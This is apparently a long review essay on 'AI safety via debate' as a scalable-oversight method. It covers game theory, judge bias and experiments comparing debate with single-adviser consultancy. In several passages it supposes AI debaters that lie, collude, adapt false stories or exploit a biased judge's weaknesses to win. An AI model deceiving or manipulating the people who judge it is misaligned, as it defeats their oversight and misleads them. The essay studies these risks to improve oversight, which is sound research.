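Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two interested parties, and finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. But according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Shin's two advocates each receive an independent piece of evidence, while the investigator receives only one. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model for both debaters to keep them equally strong. Two copies may share the same errors, so the second may add less information than an independent witness would.

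Without that extra evidence, the comparison is less one-sided. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) assume that evidence is costly and that the parties know more than a neutral investigator. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while the investigator averages a sample, and neither method is always better.

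### What happened when researchers paid experts to disagree

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested a zero-sum payment in the laboratory. Participants answered maths problems with two possible answers, taken from a US university entrance test. They gained 50 cents for each correct answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. Before each problem, two other participants, the "experts", saw the solution and recommended an answer, and they were allowed to lie. One expert gained 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. Everyone knew that the experts' incentives were opposed, but the participants answering the problems didn't know which expert gained from correct answers.

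Game theorists would expect participants to ignore both experts, since they could not tell whom to trust, but participants did better than a control group working alone. The improvement came from problems on which both experts told the truth, apparently because participants assumed that opponents who agree must be right. That assumption is useful when experts often tell the truth, but it would also help experts who collude. It would mislead anyone who watched Alice and Bob endorse the same popular falsehood before a partisan judge.

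In another version, the experts could exchange reasons over three turns. They always contradicted each other, and having to give reasons did not make them more truthful. Participants still made better decisions than when the experts gave no reasons, so the arguments themselves must have helped, which is encouraging for debate. Fines for lying also improved decisions, and small fines could work as well as large ones. But the researchers could impose fines only because they knew the solutions, so fines can't be used for questions without a known answer.

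*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) tested competing testimony on maths problems, where no participant had any reason to want a particular answer. It found that competing testimony alone still did not make unsophisticated participants decide like sophisticated ones.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in cases where the decisive facts never came out. Decision-makers in the adversarial version were more likely to divide the money at stake equally, and they did not draw the inferences from missing evidence that Shin's theory requires. A value-laden dispute may have no decisive fact to reveal, and opposition might then encourage the judge to split the difference. Splitting the difference can be a fair way to settle a dispute over money, but it isn't evidence that the truth lies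 halfway between the debaters.

### When the debaters have to convince each other

The case for cooperation is stronger when there is no separate judge. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters who each want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. A debater's payoff is *u* = *wv* − *d*, where *v* is the number of true beliefs it holds at the end and *d* is the number of times it changes a belief. The weight *w* is the largest number of changes the debater would accept for one more true belief.

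The simplest version has three propositions. In the congestion-charge debate, they might be "traffic will fall", "few low-paid workers drive in" and "the charge is fair". Each can be true or false, so there are eight possible positions, one of which is correct. The argument "if traffic falls, the charge is fair" rules out the two positions in which traffic falls and the charge is unfair. A debater who holds one of those positions must move to the nearest one that remains. Both debaters benefit when arguments eliminate false positions, but each would prefer the other to have to move.

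Handfield and colleagues find that debaters who care little about truth refuse to argue, and on average half of their beliefs are true, no better than chance. At moderate values of *w*, which measures how much debaters care about truth, one debater often argues boldly while the other free-rides, choosing arguments less likely to disturb its own opinions. When *w* is high enough, both argue boldly and the dilemma disappears. In one example, this happens at *w* = 9.5 but not at 4.5.

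Over a narrow range of *w*, however, the debaters become less accurate as they care more about truth. No single strategy is stable in this range, so each debater mixes strategies in proportions that leave the other with no single best reply. The more one debater wants the truth, the more often the other must keep the debate from reaching it to maintain that balance. Even debaters who care a good deal about truth may also prefer not to take part if they sometimes accept invalid arguments, because an argument may then eliminate the correct position.

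In this model, when the debaters care enough about truth, the cooperative strategies are the bold ones, which expose contradictions. A debater can test its own position by arguing from premises it accepts to a conclusion it rejects, or test its opponent's position by doing the same with the opponent's beliefs. A zero-sum reward gives Alice a strong reason to test Bob's position and no reason to test her own, but Bob will test hers. The debaters can therefore test both positions even if neither tests its own.

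Handfield and colleagues say that hoping for cooperation is "naive" if debate is zero-sum. In their model, the debaters' interests always overlap to some extent because both want to learn something. In AI debate, the judge is the one who is supposed to learn and who may have to give up a belief. A judge with a low *w* is like the debaters who agree to disagree, but still has to give a verdict and can vote for the opinion they already held.

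### Agreeing on the test but not on the answer

Scientists sometimes combine opposition with cooperation in adversarial collaborations, where researchers with rival theories agree in advance on a test and carry it out together. Neither side has to concede anything beforehand, but both must accept that the result will count as evidence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The scholars reported mostly minor personal conflicts, high-quality results and more thoughtful debate after publication, although the projects took more effort at the start than ordinary collaborations. The projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner.

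These scholars chose to try the method, and such projects remain rare, so their experience may not be typical of what would happen if an institution required rivals to collaborate. The method also needs a question that can be tested, so Alice and Bob could agree on a trial to find out where the traffic goes, but not on one to decide what is fair.

A rule that makes AI debaters commit to a claim in advance can provide part of this benefit without requiring goodwill from either debater. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the lying debater had to name its false digit at the start. When Irving and colleagues removed that requirement and counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the honest debater's success rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. The liar could then adapt its story to the pixels already shown.

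Human rivals need goodwill partly because they have careers and reputations to protect, and may find it humiliating to abandon a theory in public. An AI debater has no career, and in the 2018 design its reward depends only on the verdict, so it can choose a different answer in the next debate without penalty. Models learn from human writing and might imitate human stubbornness, but the design rewards stubbornness only if it persuades judges.

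Within a single debate, however, the rules create something like the fear of losing face. In the holiday example, if Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob proposes Bali, she should lose. Once she has made a false claim, even by mistake, she therefore has a reason to keep defending it. Irving and colleagues suggest using a new pair of agents at each step and rewarding each pair separately. The agent playing Alice at the seventh step would then have no reason to defend a mistake made by the agent at the second. But the judge would have to score individual statements, which may be much harder than judging a whole debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

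A losing debater also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare it to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, since losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. The debater might search for a subtle but valid argument or try a misleading one. A judge who gave graded scores could discourage desperate moves, as long as one debater's score remained the negative of the other's.

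Training could go wrong even if both debaters became honest. If they stayed honest for long enough, they might forget how to point out lies, and a debater that went back to lying would win for a while. Developers could reduce this risk by also having debaters face opponents saved from earlier in training, though Irving and colleagues say this is not guaranteed to work.

Developers can change what the debaters stand to lose, but they have much less control over what the judge does. If the judge is a resident who has campaigned against the congestion charge, she may have to face her neighbours after declaring that Alice won, and dividing the points differently wouldn't change that.

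## How a judge's prior loyalties affect the verdict

Suppose the resident who campaigned against the congestion charge judges the debate about it and votes for Bob, who also opposes it. She may have started out thinking the charge was very unlikely to work, and heard too little to change her mind. She may have given Alice's evidence less weight than it deserved because she disliked the conclusion it supported. Or she may accept all of Alice's evidence but care more about the drivers who would pay. Bob wins the same point in all three cases. More debate would eventually correct a low starting estimate, but it might either correct or worsen a biased weighing of evidence, and it cannot settle a difference in values.

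### Low starting odds and discounted evidence

Suppose the charge will in fact reduce traffic, but the resident gives that claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Alice then offers an argument that the resident would be four times as likely to hear if the claim were true as if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the resident should multiply her odds by four, which makes them 4 to 9, or 31%. A second, independent argument of the same strength raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. It has to be independent because the same vehicle counts described in new words should not change her odds again.

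A judge who wants to reach the other conclusion might discount this evidence. If she takes the square root of any unwelcome ratio, for example, four to one counts as only two to one, and she needs four arguments to shift her view as far as two would shift a fair judge's. If she ignores unwelcome evidence altogether, no number of these arguments will change her mind.

| Arguments heard | Fair judge | Judge who takes the square root | Judge who ignores them |
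|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 47% | 10% |
| 4 | 97% | 64% | 10% |

Motivated reasoning is reasoning driven by a wish for a particular conclusion. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A low starting estimate of the chance that a charge is true differs from both, and may be reasonable if, say, similar charges have failed elsewhere. But politics also affects people's starting estimates. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023) found that people were more inclined to believe a statement that suited their politics, whether or not it was true.

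### Agreeing on the facts and still disagreeing

Suppose two judges accept the earlier figures, that bus passengers save 80,000 minutes a day and low-paid drivers lose 60,000. One judge counts every minute equally and supports the charge, while the other, the resident, counts a low-paid driver's minute double and opposes it. They can reach these different verdicts even if both weighed all the evidence fairly.

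Judges who start with different weights cannot converge by applying Bayes' rule. An argument shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The travel survey would report the same figures whichever weight was right, so its likelihood ratio is one, and no number of such findings would move the odds. Facts can still change the resident's vote, but only by changing the weighted totals, not the weights.

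Alice could also try to show the resident that her weighting conflicts with another of her beliefs. Perhaps the resident supported closing a bus route that low-paid workers used, because few people travelled on it. She might then revise the weighting, as the method of reflective equilibrium recommends, but she might equally decide that she was wrong about the bus route. Argument can reveal the inconsistency without determining which belief she should change. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites research by Graham and colleagues, who argue that political views differ because people weigh the same basic moral considerations differently. Irving and Askell suggest that similar analysis could help predict which moral disagreements would remain after unlimited reflection.

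### When a longer debate makes a judge worse

If debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, as Irving and Askell suggest, it should make judges above some threshold of ability better and those below it worse. A strong judge can follow arguments she couldn't have thought of, but a judge with too much confirmation bias may accept misleading sources and refuse to hear why they are misleading. The best strategy with such a judge could be "quite malicious", since a debater would win by exploiting her weaknesses.

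They give no formula, but the odds in the congestion-charge example produce a threshold of this kind. Suppose that in each exchange Alice offers an argument that favours the truth four to one, and Bob offers one that favours the falsehood two to one. Each exchange then doubles a fair judge's odds on the truth. Suppose another judge takes Bob's arguments at full strength because she welcomes them, but raises Alice's ratio to the power *k*, where *k* = 1 is fair. Each exchange multiplies this judge's odds on the truth by 4ᵏ/2, so they rise only if *k* is above ½.

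The judge who takes the square root (*k* = ½) therefore stays at 10% however long the debate lasts. If two other judges also start at 10% and hear the same ten exchanges, the one with *k* = ¾ rises to 78% and the one with *k* = ¼ falls to about 0.3%. A judge with *k* = ¼ who wanted the charge to work would discount Bob's arguments instead and become nearly certain of the truth, so a debate can move two biased judges' opinions in opposite directions.

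The threshold depends on the arguments available. If Bob can find arguments that favour the falsehood three to one, *k* must exceed 0.79. If he can find none that favour it, any judge who gives Alice's evidence some weight will eventually reach the truth. Irving and Askell have a similar doubt about their own model, which they call "only intuition". The threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. There might also be a very large middle region where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. And if there is a threshold, they don't know which side of it most people are on.

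Under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", *AI safety via debate* had raised the problem of a judge who rejects a true premise. Rejecting the premise is like giving the argument a likelihood ratio of one to one, so that it doesn't change the judge's belief. Irving and colleagues were somewhat reassured by their PSPACE result, which implies that with a good enough judge, the only practical limit is how capable the debaters are. They said it was an open question whether people are good enough judges.

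Irving and colleagues also pointed out that *k* might not be fixed. In research they cite, people scored higher on science tests when the instructions asked about knowledge instead of belief. Studies of whether time pressure increases belief bias had mixed results, and one found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced it. Debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's bias too, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. To find out, they suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring the bias again after debates of two or three steps. If the bias grew with the length of the debate, those judges would be below the threshold.

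### Rating an argument by its conclusion

Psychologists first studied belief bias with syllogisms, short arguments whose validity depends only on their form. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a typical test, in which people assume the premises are true and judge whether the conclusion follows. One argument might be that all trees have roots and maples have roots, so maples are trees. Another might be that all trees have leaves and tulips have leaves, so tulips are trees. Both are invalid for the same reason, but the flaw is easier to miss when the conclusion is true. A person who accepts the argument about maples but rejects the one about tulips is judging the conclusion rather than the reasoning.

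To study how people judge political arguments, which are rarely formally valid, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight contested political claims, such as that abortion should be legal or that cancel culture is bad for society. Each participant then read one 75-word argument for or against each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale. Some arguments gave good evidence, some relied on an endorsement from a famous person or organisation, and some undermined themselves by including evidence for the opposite conclusion in the middle.

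Participants could tell good arguments from weak ones, on average rating the good ones 0.79 points above inconsistent arguments and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. But their own opinions had a larger effect. Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed an argument's rating by about 1.95 points.

The same group has found this pattern repeatedly. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments by Deans-Browne and Singmann. In the first, agreement with an argument affected ratings about three times as much as its quality did. The researchers suspected that asking for people's opinions first had made those opinions seem relevant, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first, which made no apparent difference. In the third, the left-wing and right-wing versions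 of each inconsistent argument contained nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version whose conclusion they shared. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, found a smaller effect among 112 people, with belief changing ratings by 1.2 points and quality by 0.68. They had wondered whether an argument people agree with seems stronger because it brings other supporting points to mind, but a surprise memory test did not support this.

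A debate judge has to compare an argument for her side with one against it. On the 2024 averages, a person at the end of the belief scale would rate a weak appeal to authority for her own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. A person one step from the end would rate the good opposing argument slightly above the appeal to authority, but still below an inconsistent argument for her own side. These averages are only a rough guide to debates, because the participants rated single arguments, with no opponent to point out when an argument contradicted itself.

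It is also unclear how much of this is bias. Deans-Browne and Roth point out that a Bayesian reader's prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems. Someone with strong grounds for thinking a claim false has reason to suspect an argument for it, even before finding the mistake. In the 2024 experiment, participants rated arguments lower when they disagreed with the conclusion, but the gap between their ratings of good and bad arguments was about the same either way. In one analysis in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad, though they warn that this may depend on the statistical method. A debater therefore probably gains something by arguing well to a hostile judge, even if it isn't enough to win.

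### Judges who expect the AI to be right

A judge who doesn't care about an answer can still lean towards it because she expects the AI system that gave it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges in this position. Their questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants would have had a side to defend.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model did alone. That result had suggested that people could oversee a model simply by questioning it. On factual questions, however, longer conversations went with worse results. People took an average of 4.5 turns when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and a replication showed a larger gap. Reading-comprehension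 questions showed no such pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that works only while people know things that the model doesn't. The turn counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes.

In the first of Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They knew that the model was usually right, and it had answered three of the four correctly. After chatting with it, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, which is something like a debate with no rebuttals. This did not make them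 more accurate overall, but it did reduce the model's influence. Chatting typically multiplied a participant's odds on the model's answer by about five, but only by about three if the participant had read both arguments. Those who had read both were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check, but the suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them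 were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 74% of the time.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. If they had searched fairly and found reliable information, research should on average have made them less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning. But web searches may also be misleading on the questions that mislead GPT-4. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing some participants the opposite answer before they began. Ten people who worked without AI were right 73% of the time. Two did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment and two did worse than nearly all of them, so the group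 is too small to show whether seeing GPT-4's answer did any harm.

In the published version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. No participant judged a full debate. But the problem could arise in a full debate whenever the judge knows, or thinks she can guess, which answer the AI system would give by itself. On a political question, this could reinforce or counteract her existing loyalties. A resident who thinks AI systems favour congestion charges might lean towards Alice if she also thinks the systems are usually right, or towards Bob if she thinks they are politically biased.

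### Do people move apart when they read the same evidence?

If people discount unwelcome evidence heavily enough, showing both sides the same evidence should make them disagree more. In the classic demonstration, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two research reports, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. Participants tended to accept the report that suited them and look for faults in the other, and the two groups ended up disagreeing more. If this were typical, a debate between two equally good debaters would be one of the worst things to show to people who already disagree.

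Later experiments have mostly failed to find this. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments to test for backlash, in which people move away from the evidence they receive. They found none, even where theory made it likely. One experiment closely followed Lord and colleagues' procedure but gave some participants two reports that pointed in the same direction, which let them estimate the effect of each kind of report. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected eight details, none of which changed the conclusion.

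In an experiment on the US minimum wage, Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the position argued in the videos they watched, according to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Videos arguing for a higher minimum wage raised the hourly amount that Democrats wanted by $1.51 and the amount that Republicans wanted by $0.80. Videos arguing against it lowered these amounts by $1.38 and $1.05, respectively. Republicans began with a lower figure and still wanted less at the end. Both groups look more like the fair judges with different starting odds in the earlier example than like judges who ignore what they don't want to hear.

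The death-penalty experiment also shows how a judge can accept evidence and keep her position. Participants rated their belief that the death penalty reduces crime and their support for it on seven-point scales. Among liberals, each report that it deters murder raised belief in deterrence by 0.30 points but support by only 0.01. Among conservatives, each report that it does not deter murder lowered belief by 0.50 and support by 0.26. One explanation is that many people support or oppose the death penalty for reasons that have little to do with deterrence, such as what they think murderers deserve. Another is motivated reasoning, in which they decided to keep their conclusion and found a different reason for it. An experimenter can't tell which explanation is right from these figures, or from a debate judge's verdict alone. She would need to ask the judge what she believes about the facts,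 how much each consideration matters to her, and whether either changed during the debate.

The absence of backlash does not show that everyone weighs evidence fairly. A judge who discounts unwelcome evidence by taking its square root still moves in the right direction when she hears only one side. Some of the groups were also too small for a precise comparison, and some issues may matter more to people than the minimum wage does. In *Confronting core issues*, participants named the issue they cared about most, and the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against their position on it. Participants became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Judges might therefore react badly to a debater who insults their side, even if they would have listened to the same point made politely.

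Who makes the argument may also matter. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with about 3,270 people in Britain and the United States. Polarisation was slightly lower when a counterargument came from a supporter of the participant's own party than from an opponent or someone with no party, though the evidence was fairly weak after correction for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, an AI debater with no party would lack an advantage that a political ally has.

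Even fair judges may change their minds too slowly for a short debate. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) analysed 20 survey experiments on political persuasion and found that information typically shifts people's views slightly and durably in the direction it supports, by similar amounts across different groups. If each argument favoured the truth by only 1.2 to one, a fair judge who initially gave the truth a 10% chance would need 13 independent arguments to consider it more likely than not. A debate in which each side makes three 100-word statements is unlikely to contain that many.

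The experiments on rating arguments and those on changing minds are therefore compatible, since a person who calls an argument poor because she dislikes its conclusion can still be moved by it a little. But the debaters' reward depends on the judge's verdict about who argued better or which answer is right. In the first example, a single argument from Alice raises the resident's estimate of the chance that traffic will fall from 10% to 31%, which is the right amount. The resident still thinks Alice is probably wrong, so Bob wins and training rewards whatever he said.

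## Experiments with human judges, neutral and opinionated

The resident in the last example weighed Alice's argument properly and still voted for Bob. When a question has an answer key, experimenters can count how often real judges choose the wrong answer and test whether debate makes this more or less common. The first experiments used judges with no loyalty to either side.

### Judges with nothing at stake

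Parrish and colleagues ran two of the first experiments in 2022. Judges used brief arguments for competing answers to answer hard reading-comprehension questions about a story they had only a short time to skim. The arguments did not help them in either experiment (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*; *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*).

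Michael and colleagues (2023) used similar questions but hid the story from the judge entirely. The human debaters could read and quote it, and the debates were longer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy with a single adviser. The quotations probably explain part of this result. The judge knew they were genuine and could rely on them as evidence, like the pixels in the cat-and-dog game.

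*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and again let only the debaters read the story. Human judges were up to 88% accurate. Making the debaters more persuasive raised judges' accuracy, while making the consultants more persuasive lowered it. This fits the hope behind the original proposal for debate, that having an opponent would make persuasive skill help judges instead of misleading them. Debate also gave human judges a better sense of when they were right. When the experimenters excluded the verdicts judges were least sure of, debate still beat consultancy, however strict the cut-off.

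The debaters could supply information that these judges lacked. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and included tasks with no hidden text. Debate beat coin-toss consultancy on every task, including mathematics, coding and logic. But it consistently beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

In *Debate helps weak judges reward stronger models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied code and logic problems. According to Carro and colleagues, they found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This condition may not hold for value-laden questions. An AI system may well be better than the resident at estimating how many low-paid workers drive into the city, but it is much less clear that it is better than she is at judging how much their time matters.

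Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose a solution to a programming problem and defend it. When both solutions were wrong, the AI judge's verdicts were correct only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. They suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, whereas a lone adviser leaves more of the judge's initial doubt intact. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives another reason for abandoning this design: debaters have little incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each one only on the quality of its own answer. In debates about values, too, a judge could easily assume that one side must be right. If Alice says that the congestion charge is clearly fair and Bob says that it is clearly unfair, a judge may pick one of them without considering that reasonable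 people could weigh the costs either way.

### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and eventually kept 68 as judges, chosen for their opinions on COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific mainstream, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

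The judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. A judge first said whether a claim was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which they could question the AI advisers, and answered again. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. It could cite accurate web sources for the true side and misinformation for the false side, while the judge saw only what the advisers presented. Debate and consultancy each produced 448 usable sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes each.

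| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Mainstream judges became 6.9 points more accurate with debate and 7.5 points less accurate with consultancy. They also happened to start 0.8 points lower in the consultancy sessions, which brings the gap to 15.2 points. The abstract presents this whole gap as an improvement for mainstream judges, which makes it sound like the amount they gained from debate. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and 2.7 of those points were there before the judges read any arguments.

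Debate therefore raised accuracy by roughly seven points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to a lone consultant, but even that difference is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person, and did not find significant evidence that the advantage of debate over consultancy depended on the judge's beliefs (p = 0.13).

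The order of the sessions and the selection of judges also favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, so they did not know much more at the start, but careful readers may gain more from any exchange of arguments. A fairer comparison would have assigned judges to the two protocols at random.

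The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* extends the human experiment to climate change and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 result was about 10, so the lower figure is presumably for climate change.

### Did these judges have a side to defend?

Before the debates about COVID-19, judges who distrust vaccines were already almost as accurate as mainstream judges, at 62.0% against 64.2%. If loyalty to their side had been leading the sceptics to false answers, they should have started well behind. Equal accuracy after the debates would therefore be weak evidence that debate can overcome such loyalty.

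The claims help to explain why they didn't. Some had little to do with either side's position, such as the claim that flight has helped bats evolve protection against viruses, or that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. For others, the correct answer fitted the sceptics' views. Someone who thinks masks are useless will readily, and correctly, agree that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, while a supporter of masks may hesitate. Rahman and colleagues use this claim to show that people with broadly correct beliefs can still misjudge a specific fact.

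Average accuracy therefore combines claims on which a judge's loyalty helps with claims on which it hurts. Loyalty could have strongly affected both kinds of claim and still left the two groups with the same average. To test this, an experimenter would need to sort the claims by which side would welcome them and examine the unwelcome ones separately. The reported averages do not show whether a sceptic who has wrongly rejected a claim in favour of vaccines changes her mind when a debater presents good evidence for it.

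The closest evidence comes from the judges' confidence. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers judges had given with low confidence (up to 40 on the scale), 50% of those given with moderate confidence and only 33.3% of those given with high confidence (above 70). People may be sure of an answer out of loyalty or because they think they remember the facts, so confidence measures loyalty only indirectly. Still, the pattern suggests that debate did least for the mistakes a committed partisan would be most likely to make. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence mistakes, but the difference from debate could easily be chance.

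On average, both groups of judges seem to have been above Irving and Askell's threshold, below which debate makes judges worse. A minority could still have been below it, especially on the claims that mattered most to them.

### Mistaken beliefs without loyalty

Carro and colleagues instead used judges who held false beliefs about things they had little reason to care about. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people don't follow closely, including mirror molecules, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote a pair of general statements, one true and one false, and ten pairs of more specific ones.

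For example, a participant first chose between two statements, that humans have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not managed to. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". The next question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and later gave it up. Someone who believes no supersonic aircraft exist will tend to choose the second answer. The participant then read a debate on the question about the United States and answered it again.

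Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the debates without knowing what the judge believed. Each had to argue consistently with one of the general statements, so the debater on the false side of this example had to maintain that supersonic aircraft had never worked reliably. Each participant judged only one debate, so they could not carry over what they had learned from earlier ones. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, and 261 of them judged alone.

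Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. As in the COVID-19 experiment, judges improved with two opposed advisers but not with one.

The debate judges, however, started ten points lower, mostly because the erroneous judges in that condition got only 20% of the specific questions right beforehand, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy condition. Starting so far below chance left them more room to improve. Final accuracy differed by only 8.9 points, and with groups of this size, the rough 95% confidence interval for that difference is −6 to 24 points. The debate judges' final score of 57.6% is also compatible with guessing, since its 95% interval is about 47% to 67%.

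The conditions also differed in format. Participants in the consultancy condition chatted with the consultant and could ask it questions, while those in the debate condition read a finished transcript. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent, although being able to ask questions should, if anything, have helped consultancy.

Accuracy rose in both groups of debate judges, from 61.7% to 70.2% among grounded judges and from 20.0% to 44.4% among erroneous judges, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the erroneous judges still gave the wrong answer at the end. The labels may also be imperfect, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts in each field verify them. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs,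 which a well-informed person might reject if she took "organs" to mean ones that work in a patient.

Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim within the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed her general belief about supersonic aircraft, she should do better on this question too. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as those who were asked about the claim they had read.

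Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims. That would matter for training, because a judge who has corrected a misunderstanding of the subject is more useful than one who has only learned which of two sentences to pick. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the difference between the two conditions could have been anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Participants also answered different questions before and after the debate, so some of the change may reflect differences in how hard the questions were.

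### What the opponent changed

In both experiments, some judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one and others switched from right to wrong, which the averages don't show. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate the number of judgments in each group.

| Experiment and protocol | Initially wrong, then corrected | Initially right, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
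| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Obscure science, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Obscure science, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges who were right at the start and stayed right; it corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did. This fits the earlier experiment with images and *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which full consultancy led AI judges to agree wrongly much more often than debate did.

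The table also shows that in the science experiment, 35% of the judges who were initially wrong switched answers, compared with only 11% of those who were initially right. If the judges had simply guessed again, both groups would have been equally likely to switch. Starting below chance therefore doesn't fully explain their improvement, and they must have learned something from the debates.

On the COVID-19 claims, debate protected mainstream judges most from giving up correct answers. These judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions, but in only 8.6% of all their debate sessions. Among sceptics, the figures were about 15% and 11%, and the overall pattern of answer changes did not differ significantly between the protocols.

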